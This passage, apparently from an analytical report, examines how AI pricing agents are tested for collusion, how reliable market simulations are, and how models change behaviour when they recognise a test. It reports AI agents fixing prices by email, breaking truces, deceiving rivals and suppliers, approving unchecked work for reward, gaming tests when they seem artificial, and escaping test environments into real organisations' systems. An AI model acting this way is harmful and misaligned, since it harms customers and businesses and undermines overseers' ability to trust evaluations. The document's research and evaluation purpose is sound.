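The pattern still makes sense given the models' opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude largely stopped reacting to their rivals. Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, which raised its rivals' prices. In the four-model market, one Gemini seller was not enough to raise the others' prices, and half of the runs ended near the Nash level.

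When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini raised the price but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore tend to find one that had followed a rival's high price and slightly undercut it.

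Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT-5 nano, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. GPT-5 nano kept moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding to those changes.

The market with Gemini and GPT-5 nano also shows that small tests can mislead. Ten runs on 16 September 2026 had an average profit gain of 0.05, and ten more the next day, with the same settings, averaged 0.65. One such gap among eleven markets could be chance, or one of the providers might have changed its model overnight. In either case, a firm that tested only on the first day would have reported a competitive market.

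### When a partner is replaced

Rivals can also change after the agents have started work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied what happens to collusion between language models when one partner leaves, using a task of checking code rather than setting prices. Two agents check each other's work and may approve it only after reading the partner's complete log. The log is always too long for the messages they can send, but approval earns a reward, so both agents eventually approve work they haven't properly checked. Cahyono then erased one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a newcomer.

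When the reward was off, the new agent always followed the rule, but the agent that kept its memory still approved unchecked work in 56 to 99 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories while the reward was off ended this behaviour in all three models. When the reward was still on, pairs with one new agent often returned to mutual approval. Gemini pairs did so within five tasks in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

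The Q-learners' collusion, by contrast, depended on a particular partner. If language models also carry habits from one rival to the next when they set prices, a test that starts with empty notes will miss what an agent has picked up after months in a market. A small pricing trial by Cahyono leaves this question open. In three markets with collusive prices, replacing one of the two agents left prices in that range for only 9 of 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when both agents stayed. But the new agents had opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price allowed, so the replacements disrupted collusion by pushing prices even higher.

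### How many combinations a test would need

Suppose a tester considers five models, four prompts and three data settings. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to set up one agent. If four sellers each choose one of these, and it makes no difference which seller has which agent, the number of possible markets is

(63 × 62 × 61 × 60) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 595,665

A firm that tests only its own agent can keep that set-up fixed, but there are still 62 × 61 × 60 / 6 = 37,820 possible line-ups of its three rivals. At the scale of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, with 20 runs of 200 rounds and four sellers, each line-up takes 16,000 calls to a model, and all of them together take about 605 million. Keppo and colleagues needed 2,235 hours of computing for ten line-ups. At that rate, all 37,820 would take more than 900 years on the same equipment.

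Published experiments cover very few of the possible combinations of rivals and deployment settings. Four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 ways, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested 11 of them, all with one prompt and one data setting. None of the 11 had three sellers using one model and the fourth using another. Adding three possible update frequencies to the grid would raise the number of rival combinations from 37,820 to 988,260.

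Testing one setting at a time would take far fewer runs than testing every combination, but it works only if the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the others. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the settings interact, since hiding prices had a large effect between similar agents and a smaller one between different agents. Bichler and colleagues judge testing every combination infeasible, but they also consider a test with one prompt, one market or one opponent insufficient.

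Random sampling is a reasonable compromise. If a firm drew 300 of the 37,820 rival combinations at random and found no high prices, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the combinations produced them. About 375 combinations could still do so, and the real market might be among them. Firms also don't choose their software at random. If most of them buy the same popular product, a few combinations will be far more common than the rest, and a tester should begin with those.

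The grid may also leave out the prompts that matter most. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the strategic guidance shared by pricing agents. The revised guidance produced more stable tacit collusion, even in test markets that the rewriting process had not used. A firm that lets software improve its prompts this way could end up with wording that no tester thought to include.

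At any given time, though, a real market contains only one combination, and simulating it takes 16,000 calls. Finding out which combination it is is difficult because firms keep their prompts and data private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. An authority that could demand this information from all four sellers could simulate their actual agents together, but it would have to repeat the test whenever a seller changed its model, prompt or data.

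## Business simulations run before model release, and agents that recognise a test

In the price games described so far, an agent could only set a price. AI developers and outside evaluators also test new models in richer business simulations around the time of release. The best known is Vending-Bench Arena, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, in which several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. The models have often fixed prices. They have also often recognised that the market is simulated, so it is hard to infer what they would do in a real one.

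### The set-up and its incentives

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The Arena puts several machines at the same location and lets the agents trade with each other.

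The score depends only on the bank balance at the end of the year. The only stated penalty for a weak performer is that its run ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the goal differently, as making more money than the other models. This matters for collusion because a cartel that adds $1,000 to every balance helps an agent whose goal is a high balance, but not one whose goal is to finish first. The second agent would gain from a cartel mainly by breaking it.

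The agents also know when the year ends. Nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day, so sellers have a reason to cut prices then. If they all expect this, they have less reason to keep their prices up the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Real shops rarely know their last day of trading, so in this respect collusion should be harder in the Arena than in a real market.

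Other features of the simulations make collusion easier. In the games of July 2026, the agents could write to a "management" address, which always replied that it had received the report and might act on it, but never intervened. A real firm that used pricing agents would have lawyers, as would its competitors.

Long games are expensive to repeat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees for one solo year of $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' Arena comparisons since June 2026 therefore use only four to six games each.

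### Agreements made by email

Most of the collusion in the Arena is explicit. In one July game, the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling, adds that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

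The one-cent cut was tempting because customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest option. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller that charges $2.14 earns 64 cents a bottle on all of them, almost three times as much. The extra profit from one day of undercutting equals about two days of cartel profit. A longer price war would cancel that gain, so patient sellers could have kept to the floor.

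In a real market, such emails would be the evidence courts look for to establish an agreement, and ordinary cartel law would apply. A firm could also prevent them by giving its agent no way to contact competitors. Neither remedy works in the price games where agents can't send messages and see only prices and sales.

A model that refuses to join cartels may still charge high prices without one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel in its Arena games against Claude models, but two earlier versions, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, priced above the Nash level in the silent two-seller market. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ. The Arena mostly tests whether models refuse illegal offers rather than whether they price competitively, and its published scores are bank balances, which can't be converted into a profit gain.

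The emails show that some models understand how to sustain a high price. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a message in which Claude Opus 4.8 warned a rival that it would be the first to run out of money in a price war. The message ended, "Please restore your benchmark prices and I'll keep holding mine right there." This is an explicit offer of a reward-punishment scheme in Harrington's sense. Whether the same model would carry out such a scheme silently would have to be tested in the price games.

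### Results from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

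An agent could win without colluding. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April with clean tactics. Opus 4.8, tested in May, fixed prices less often than its predecessors, though in one game it joined an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five games in which the next model, Claude Fable 5, played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

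Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in its internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The emails are stronger evidence that the models differ. Fable 5 sent its rivals roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high, so it sent over twelve times as many coordination emails.

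In July, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act but later proposed similar arrangements. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

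Two months later, the result reversed when Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, though it still lied to suppliers about the prices it was paying elsewhere. A forecast of collusion based on Opus 5 would have been wrong about its successor.

Four games without a cartel are weak evidence that an agent will not join one. A model that colluded in half of all games would still avoid collusion in four consecutive games about 6 per cent of the time. The change from cartels in six out of six games to none out of four is too large to attribute to chance, but the rivals changed along with the Claude model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed the $2.15 floor, was no longer playing. The thirty refusals are better evidence about Opus 5.5 because they were its own decisions.

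Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens in a group. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced five days before the press reported the cartels that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published eight experiments on groups of Claude agents. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one in which three identical agents, on separate virtual machines, had contradictory tasks on the same software. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that such encounters could turn into sabotage and escalation. These agents weren't selling anything, so the experiment can't forecast prices, but it supports testing agents together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also concludes that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group.

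### Project Vend and other real businesses

Andon Labs released the first Vending-Bench in early 2025. Within months, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same job in a real office. In Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the model could search the web, keep notes and set prices, and that it talked to customers through the office's messaging system. Its instruction to make a profit by stocking popular products was much like the simulation's.

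During long runs of the simulation, models sometimes lost track of their situation, and one Claude model tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. A similar failure later occurred in the office, where Claude promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

The simulation gave less warning of the pricing mistakes. Its customers followed a demand formula, whereas Anthropic's employees could argue with Claude and talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. Anthropic also reported that Claude sold metal cubes below cost and charged $3 for a soft drink that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. Andon Labs later drew on its experience with real machines when it added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2.

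Project Vend cannot confirm or refute the Arena's cartels, because the office shop had no rival agent to collude with. Neither can the seven real machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), because although agents set their prices, the machines stood in different companies' offices. A real-world equivalent of the Arena would need independently owned machines side by side, each with its own agent.

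A newer trial shows that simulated profits can be a poor guide to real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had turned $500 into an average of $15,515 in Vending-Bench 2. Seventy-seven hours is a short time for a new business, and these were not vending machines, but a firm that used the simulated balance to forecast earnings would have been badly misled.

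### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters here because a model may collude either more or less when it believes the market is not real.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, as a pricing agent does, than on chats.

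Anthropic uses a narrower measure for its 2026 models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports high scores in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures rose during 2026 but can't be compared with those for 2025.

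A model can also recognise a specific benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered the paper behind it, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs' description of the benchmark does list failing suppliers and refund demands. An agent competing in a real market would not have these reasons for caution, so the test probably understated how well the model could run a shop.

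### How recognition changes behaviour

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent.

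The experiment is small, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that it behaved best where the temptation looked artificial. Garra similarly found that DeepSeek-V3.1 usually lowered its prices when told of supervision.

In the Arena, however, recognising the simulation sometimes made collusion easier for agents to justify. Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" before it joined the agreement that raised drinks prices by 34 per cent. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

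The same awareness could have the opposite effect within one model. Opus 4.8 declined another offer to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs attributes its refusals more to fear of consequences than to ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had refused because it valued integrity more than short-term gains. A refusal based on integrity should depend less on whether the model thinks a simulation's rules penalise collusion, so it is a better basis for a forecast.

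These explanations come from the models' written reasoning, which, as discussed earlier, is an unreliable guide to how they set prices. The explanations show that a model can use the simulation as an excuse to collude, but not how often it would have colluded without that excuse.

### The Volkswagen comparison

The Volkswagen emissions case is the standard comparison for a product that behaves better under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the full emissions controls.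 On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on the road.

Business simulations have the same weakness when their design is public and stays the same between models. A model trained on the published description may recognise the set-up, as the engine software recognised the speed schedule.

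The comparison with Volkswagen fails in two respects. First, Volkswagen wrote its software to pass the test, whereas a language model can recognise a test even if nobody at the firm intended it to (the section on proposals for testing covers safeguards against deliberate gaming). Second, the cars were always cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, so a regulator who knew about the software would have known that the results understated emissions. A language model may collude less in a test because it predicts punishment, or more because it predicts that there will be no real victims.

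### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model could also mistake a real system for a simulated one. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

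Some of what a model encounters during a test can be real, so a model that assumes everything is simulated could harm actual companies.

A live pricing agent could also mistake a real shop for a simulated one, especially if its training included many simulated shops. It receives prices and sales as text, much as it would in the standard simulated market, and may have few clues that real customers are paying.

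### Which way the forecast errs

The effect of both mistakes depends on how differently the agent behaves when it thinks the market is simulated. Let c be the share of markets in which it colludes when it believes that they are real, and k the share when it believes that they are simulated. Suppose that it recognises a share r of tests as simulations and mistakes a share w of real markets for simulations. If the test otherwise resembles the real market, then

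collusion in the test = c + r(k − c)

collusion in the real market = c + w(k − c)

error of the forecast = (r − w)(k − c)

For example, an agent might collude in 34 per cent of markets it thinks are real and 7 per cent of those it thinks are simulated. If it recognised 43 per cent of tests and never mistook a real market for a test, it would collude in about 22 per cent of tests but 34 per cent of real markets. If the two collusion rates were reversed, it would collude in 19 per cent of tests but only 7 per cent of real markets.

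Mistaking real markets for simulations changes how often an agent colludes in real markets rather than in tests. If the second agent made this mistake as often as it recognised tests, it would collude in 19 per cent of real markets too. The forecast would then be accurate, but the extra collusion would leave customers worse off. If the agent made the mistake more often than it recognised tests, the test would underestimate collusion in real markets.

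The reasoning of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that an Arena with no enforcement may overstate how readily those models would form explicit cartels in a market they believed to be real. A test that is plainly a check on conduct is more likely to understate collusion, especially with a model like Fable 5.2. Both biases may be smaller in the silent price games, where matching a rival's high price is mostly lawful and a model has less reason to hide or excuse it.

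A tester can estimate k − c by running the same market twice, once labelled as a simulation and once made to look in every way like a real business. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its models act on the recognition that they are being tested, but says little about the direction or size of the effect. It is harder to measure w before deployment, because it depends on how the agent interprets a real market.

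## How a market simulation can be validated

An agent that follows the same strategy in a simulation and in a real shop will still charge different prices if the simulated customers, costs or rivals differ from the real ones. Researchers check for such differences by comparing the model's output with real data that was not used to build it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, use the standard of operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. A textbook market is accurate enough for a proof of concept, but a forecast that one retailer's agent will raise prices by 8 per cent requires a much closer match to real data.

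Market simulations are a type of agent-based model. The modeller writes rules for individual buyers and sellers, lets them interact, and observes the market as a whole. Economists have argued for decades about how to validate such models, and most of the problems they found also affect pricing simulations. But a pricing simulation can run the firm's actual software, whereas the agents in most agent-based models are simplified models of people. The modeller then has to validate only the demand, the costs and the rivals.

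### One price, several explanations

In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling built a model in which neighbourhoods became segregated because households preferred neighbours like themselves. Larooij and Törnberg note that real segregation has other explanations, such as discriminatory lending. The model shows that preferences could produce segregation, but not that they caused it in real neighbourhoods.

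Models with different causal mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) call this problem under-determination in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*. One of their examples is an evolutionary model of economic growth that reproduces the same paths of output, capital and wages as conventional growth models do.

In pricing, the problem starts with having to estimate the Nash and monopoly benchmarks in a real market. Suppose two identical firms in the standard market both charge 1.60, and each sells 45.4 units per 100 shoppers. An authority knows the demand formula but has to estimate the unit cost, which is really 1.00.

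| Estimated unit cost | Nash price | Monopoly price | Nash profit | Monopoly profit | Profit at 1.60 | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.381 | 1.899 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 31.8 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 (true) | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 27.3 | 0.43 |
| 1.10 | 1.563 | 1.953 | 21.3 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 0.16 |
| 1.142 | 1.600 | 1.966 | 20.8 | 28.7 | 20.8 | 0.00 |

An error of 10 per cent in the cost changes the profit gain from 0.43 to 0.61 or 0.16, depending on the direction of the error, and an error of 14 per cent can make the collusion disappear. Prices and sales are the same in every row, so more data on them would not show which row is right.

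Errors in the demand model have a similar effect. If shoppers were less willing to switch sellers, with μ at 0.34 instead of 0.25, 1.60 would be the Nash price even at a cost of 1.00. Each firm would sell 43.3 units per 100 shoppers instead of 45.4. The authority would have to know how many shoppers looked at the products and bought neither to notice the difference.

When economists lack cost data, they often assume that firms compete and solve the Nash formula from the first section, p − c = μ/(1 − s), for the cost. Here that gives 1.60 − 0.25/(1 − 0.454) = 1.142, the last row of the table. Because the method assumes competition, it always gives a profit gain of zero, even if the firms are colluding. An authority looking for collusion therefore needs separate evidence about costs, such as the firms' accounts.

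Economists do estimate demand, so *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes too far in concluding that nobody can measure the extent of real collusion through profits because real demand functions are unknown. But the table shows how much a modest error in those estimates can matter.

### Too many settings to choose from

A model with enough adjustable settings can reproduce almost anything. Larooij and Törnberg recall John von Neumann's remark that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant. The standard market with two sellers has six: two product qualities, two costs, μ and the outside option. The agents add more, including the prompt, the memory and the data they receive. An analyst could adjust these settings in dozens of ways to get a simulated price of 1.60, so getting that price would prove little.

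One remedy is to require the model to match several facts at once, such as the price level and how much prices rise when costs do. In the table, when both firms' cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the Nash price rises by 0.09 but the monopoly price by only 0.03. With this demand formula, competing firms pass on about 90 per cent of a shared cost increase and a full cartel under 30 per cent. An authority that had observed prices during a rise in wholesale costs could therefore rule out some explanations that fit the price level equally well. It could also check whether the model matches how often prices change and how far each seller follows a rival's price cut.

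Windrum and colleagues describe a calibration method, proposed by Werker and Brenner, that shows how uncertain the results are. The modeller starts with a range for each unknown setting, using wider ranges where the data are poor. After many runs, the modeller discards the combinations whose output conflicts with the real data and looks for what the remaining ones have in common. A pricing tester could run the firm's agent with costs from 0.90 to 1.10 and several values of μ, keep the simulated markets that reproduced the sales recorded before deployment, and report the range of price increases across them. The range will mislead if none of the original candidates resembled the real market. Windrum and colleagues also warn that calibration leads modellers to focus on whatever they can easily measure.

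Validation is also difficult because a simulation can be run many times, while a real market has only one history. For example, half of the simulated markets with four DeepSeek sellers had competitive prices and half had much higher prices, so either outcome in a single real market would be consistent with the simulation. Testing such a forecast requires pooling results from many similar markets and assuming that the same process is at work in all of them.

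The tester must also decide which period to compare. If agents start near the competitive price and take months to raise their prices, the last 50 rounds of a simulation will not resemble the first weeks in a shop. Windrum and colleagues caution that a badly chosen period can lead a researcher to reject a correct model.

Finally, a pattern may hold only for the inputs that produced it. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends testing a model's robustness before using it to judge policies. It also distinguishes checking whether the output resembles real data from checking whether the parts of the model resemble the parts of the real system. A pricing simulation that runs the real agent but represents customers with a formula can do well on the second check for the agent and badly for the customers.

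### When firms change their behaviour

A simulation that passes all these checks on last year's data may still fail next year. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adapt their behaviour to the new policy. Lucas aimed this argument, known as the Lucas critique, at macroeconomic forecasts, but it applies readily to pricing agents.

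A shop manager might set the price at 1.925 every spring and ignore what the competitor does. A simulated rival fitted to the manager's records will not respond to price cuts either. An agent can profitably undercut this rival in every round, so the simulation will forecast lower prices. But once the competitor deploys the agent, the manager may notice the lost sales and buy software that responds to any cut the next day. A cut to 1.662 then earns the agent an extra 7.4 on the first day and may cost it 11.5 on every day that both firms charge the Nash price, so the agent may well learn not to cut. The forecast can therefore be wrong even though the records were accurate, because they described a rival that had no reason to react quickly.

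New rules may also weaken the relationship between test scores and live prices. If an authority starts to approve agents by their scores, firms will choose agents that score well.

Windrum and colleagues discuss a related problem with "what if" questions, citing Cowan and Foray's view that it is extremely difficult to construct alternative histories of an economy because chance events have lasting effects and the economy's structure changes over time. Someone testing pricing software can avoid part of the problem by running the rivals' new software instead of extrapolating from their old behaviour, but that requires knowing in advance which software the rivals will buy.

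### Simulations built from language models

Researchers have recently begun using language models to play voters, shoppers or social media users in agent-based models. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the simulated conversations seemed believable, and 22 used such judgements as their main method. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), also reported that most studies used a single run and that none had done the necessary sensitivity analysis.

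Pricing experiments do better on the number of runs, with 20 or more in several studies. They also avoid a central criticism in the review, that language models imitate people poorly, because a firm that plans to deploy a language model can be simulated with that same model. The criticism still applies when language models play customers or human rivals.

Larooij and Törnberg propose that researchers should, at minimum, validate the mechanism the model is meant to explain, use data from real people or experiments registered in advance, and report several runs with some checks of the key settings. For pricing, the first requirement means comparing how sellers respond to a price cut, not whether an agent's explanations sound like a sales manager's.

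One study in the review shows how a tester could meet the second requirement for simulated shoppers. It gave its agents part of the purchase history from an Amazon data set and kept the rest to check whether they would buy the same things. A pricing test would also need to check that the right number of shoppers leave when a price rises, because agents that buy correctly at the old prices may not respond correctly to new ones.

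Language models also create a problem that older simulations did not have. Their training data includes scientific papers, so a result that seems to emerge from a simulation may be recalled from those papers. Papers have used the standard market since 2020, often with the same costs and qualities. A simple check is to multiply all prices and costs by the same number and adjust the demand formula so that the economics stays the same. A large change in the price index would then be a warning that the agent is reacting to familiar numbers or to how the numbers are written.

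*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of a prompt alone can change a simulation's result. Language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation corresponds to a high price. The prompt always described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, but the researchers wrote this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, two of these formats produced cooperation rates 76 percentage points apart, over 30 runs each. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point.

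This sensitivity matters differently for the firm's own agent and for its simulated rivals. If the firm's agent cooperates more when its instructions are in a table, and the firm will use a table, then the effect is real. If a simulated rival cooperates more for the same reason, the forecast depends on the tester's arbitrary choice of format. Repeating the test with the rivals' prompts in several formats would show how much the forecast changes.

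Ye and colleagues recommend more checks for stronger claims. A study that explores what might happen needs the fewest, one that explains why it happens needs more, and one that advises on policy needs the most. A decision to approve or ban an agent belongs in the last group.

### The record of merger simulation

Economists have long used a related kind of simulation to predict the effects of mergers, and they have checked those predictions against what happened. The analyst estimates demand from past prices and sales, infers each firm's costs by assuming that firms charge Nash prices, and calculates new Nash prices with the merging firms under one owner. If the only two sellers in the standard market merged, the method would predict a price rise of 31 per cent, from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

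Prices also change for other reasons, so a fair comparison needs a control group. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes studies that compare prices after a merger with prices in similar markets that the merger did not affect. One of these studies measured the effects of 28 hospital mergers this way, then compared those effects with the predictions.

One successful prediction concerned a merger of painkiller makers in Sweden. In Verboven's 2013 version of *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, the model had predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by up to 34 per cent, and they raised them by 42 per cent. The published version (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016) reports that the model wrongly predicted a larger increase for the smaller of the merging firms. It also underestimated the response of competitors, some of which raised prices by more than 10 per cent. The second error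 is worrying for simulations of pricing agents, because rivals' responses largely determine the result.

Simulations can also predict price increases that are too large. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) compares two models of the same merger across many markets. The standard model assumed Nash pricing and predicted an average increase of 6.66 per cent. A more flexible model, which learned from data how firms set prices, predicted 2.16 per cent and was much closer to what happened. The standard model's mean squared error was 366, against 67 for the flexible one, so its root-mean-square error was more than twice as large. The median predictions were close, at 1.45 and 2.05 per cent. The standard model's average was high because, in a few markets that the merger brought close to monopoly, its assumption about how the remaining firms would behave led to predicted increases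 of up to 40 per cent.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and covers 101 mergers of makers of packaged consumer goods. The predicted price changes were typically larger than the real ones, but full simulations identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler methods did, such as rules based on market structure. A simulation can therefore be useful for ranking cases even when it gets the size of the price changes wrong. An authority might similarly use simulations of pricing agents to decide which agents to examine first.

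Merger simulation is in several respects easier than simulating pricing agents. Its demand formulas come from real sales in the market concerned, while most studies of pricing agents use textbook values. A merger changes only the ownership, and the people who have set prices for years usually continue to do so. If merger predictions still miss by this much, forecasts of the exact price a new agent will charge deserve less confidence, at least until someone has checked a comparable number of them.

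### Comparing the simulation with the live system

An authority may not need a perfect copy of the market if it can measure where the copy is inaccurate. *The reality gap*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, proposes a statistical way to do this. Companies often cannot duplicate a large platform offline, because its ranking systems, advertising auctions and prices react to one another and to live users. Privacy law may also require them to use artificial customer data. Oxera warns that a simplified test environment can then hide risks and create a false sense of security.

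The method compares which factors best predict the outcome in the test environment and in the live system. In Oxera's invented example, an online marketplace may be favouring its own brands in search results. Whether the platform owns a product has an importance score of 0.35 in the live system but only 0.05 in the test. The test environment is evidently missing whatever gives the platform's products their advantage, so finding no favouritism there would be little evidence that the live system has none. If the main factors match, investigators can trust the test more. They can also repeat the comparison for particular product categories, or for combinations of factors such as ownership together with a promotion.

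For a pricing agent, the outcome would be its next price, and the factors would include its costs, stock, recent sales and rivals' last prices. If rivals' prices best predicted the agent's next price in the real shop but barely predicted it in the simulation, the simulated rivals would be a poor substitute for the real ones, and a forecast of collusion based on them would be unreliable.

Matching importance scores are limited evidence that an agent behaves the same way in the simulation and the shop. The scores do not show the direction of an effect, so rivals' prices could be equally important whether the agent responds to a price cut by lowering its own price or by raising it. They also miss constant differences. If the agent always charged 0.10 more in the shop than in the simulation, every factor could have the same importance in both.

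The main limitation of testing before deployment is the lack of live data from the new agent. A firm could compare the simulation with its existing prices, but people or older software set those, so a match would help validate the simulated customers without testing the simulation's predictions about the new agent. Data from an earlier version of the agent would be more relevant, although changing the model can alter prices a great deal. The firm could also launch the agent in a few shops first and compare the simulation with the results, but this would expose some customers to the risk that the test was supposed to detect.

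### Whether simple markets understate or overstate collusion

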